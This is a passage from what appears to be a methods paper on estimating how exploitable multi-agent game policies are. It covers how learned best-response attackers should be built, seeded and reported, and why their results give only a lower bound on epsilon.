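| Bighashdel and colleagues, particle games | best of three learned attackers | 100,000 episodes | three seeds |
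| Rudolph and colleagues | exact | not applicable | ten new seeds per setting |

A reader can interpret a measured ε only if the report answers several questions.

The reported error may be the largest gain any player could get by deviating alone, the sum of the players' gains, or half that sum. The report should state which one it uses and give the range of possible returns.

The important details about an attacker are what it observes, how much memory it has, what kind of policy it can represent and whether it has access to the opponent's policy. In a POMG, at least one attacker should have memory, even if the policies under test do not. Using different kinds of attackers is more useful than using several copies of one kind, as the poker results show.

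Plotting the attacker's winnings against training time shows whether it had stopped improving, which a single number cannot show, and how hard the weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a chess program with one obscure losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, though the first is far stronger.

Both the policies and the attackers need to be trained with several random seeds. If each attacker independently has a 30% chance of finding a weakness, three attackers all miss it about a third of the time, and ten all miss it about 3% of the time. A claim about one particular policy should be based on the strongest attacker, because averaging over attackers understates how exploitable the policy is.

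**How large is the statistical error?** The confidence interval should come from new games played after choosing the attacker. It accounts only for chance in those games. If an attacker gains 0.05 ± 0.01, the true ε is probably at least 0.04, but it could be 0.5 because another attacker might gain more.

Researchers can test the attacker on a smaller version of the game with a known exact solution, or against a policy with a deliberate flaw. If the attacker misses the flaw, it is inadequate. Success in the small game is weaker evidence, because an attacker that finds 95% of the gain there may do worse in a large game.

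An upper bound on ε needs different evidence, such as a guarantee for each player in a zero-sum game or a proof that no better response exists. Without such evidence, a learned attacker's result is accurately reported as "ε is at least 0.04", with the confidence level.
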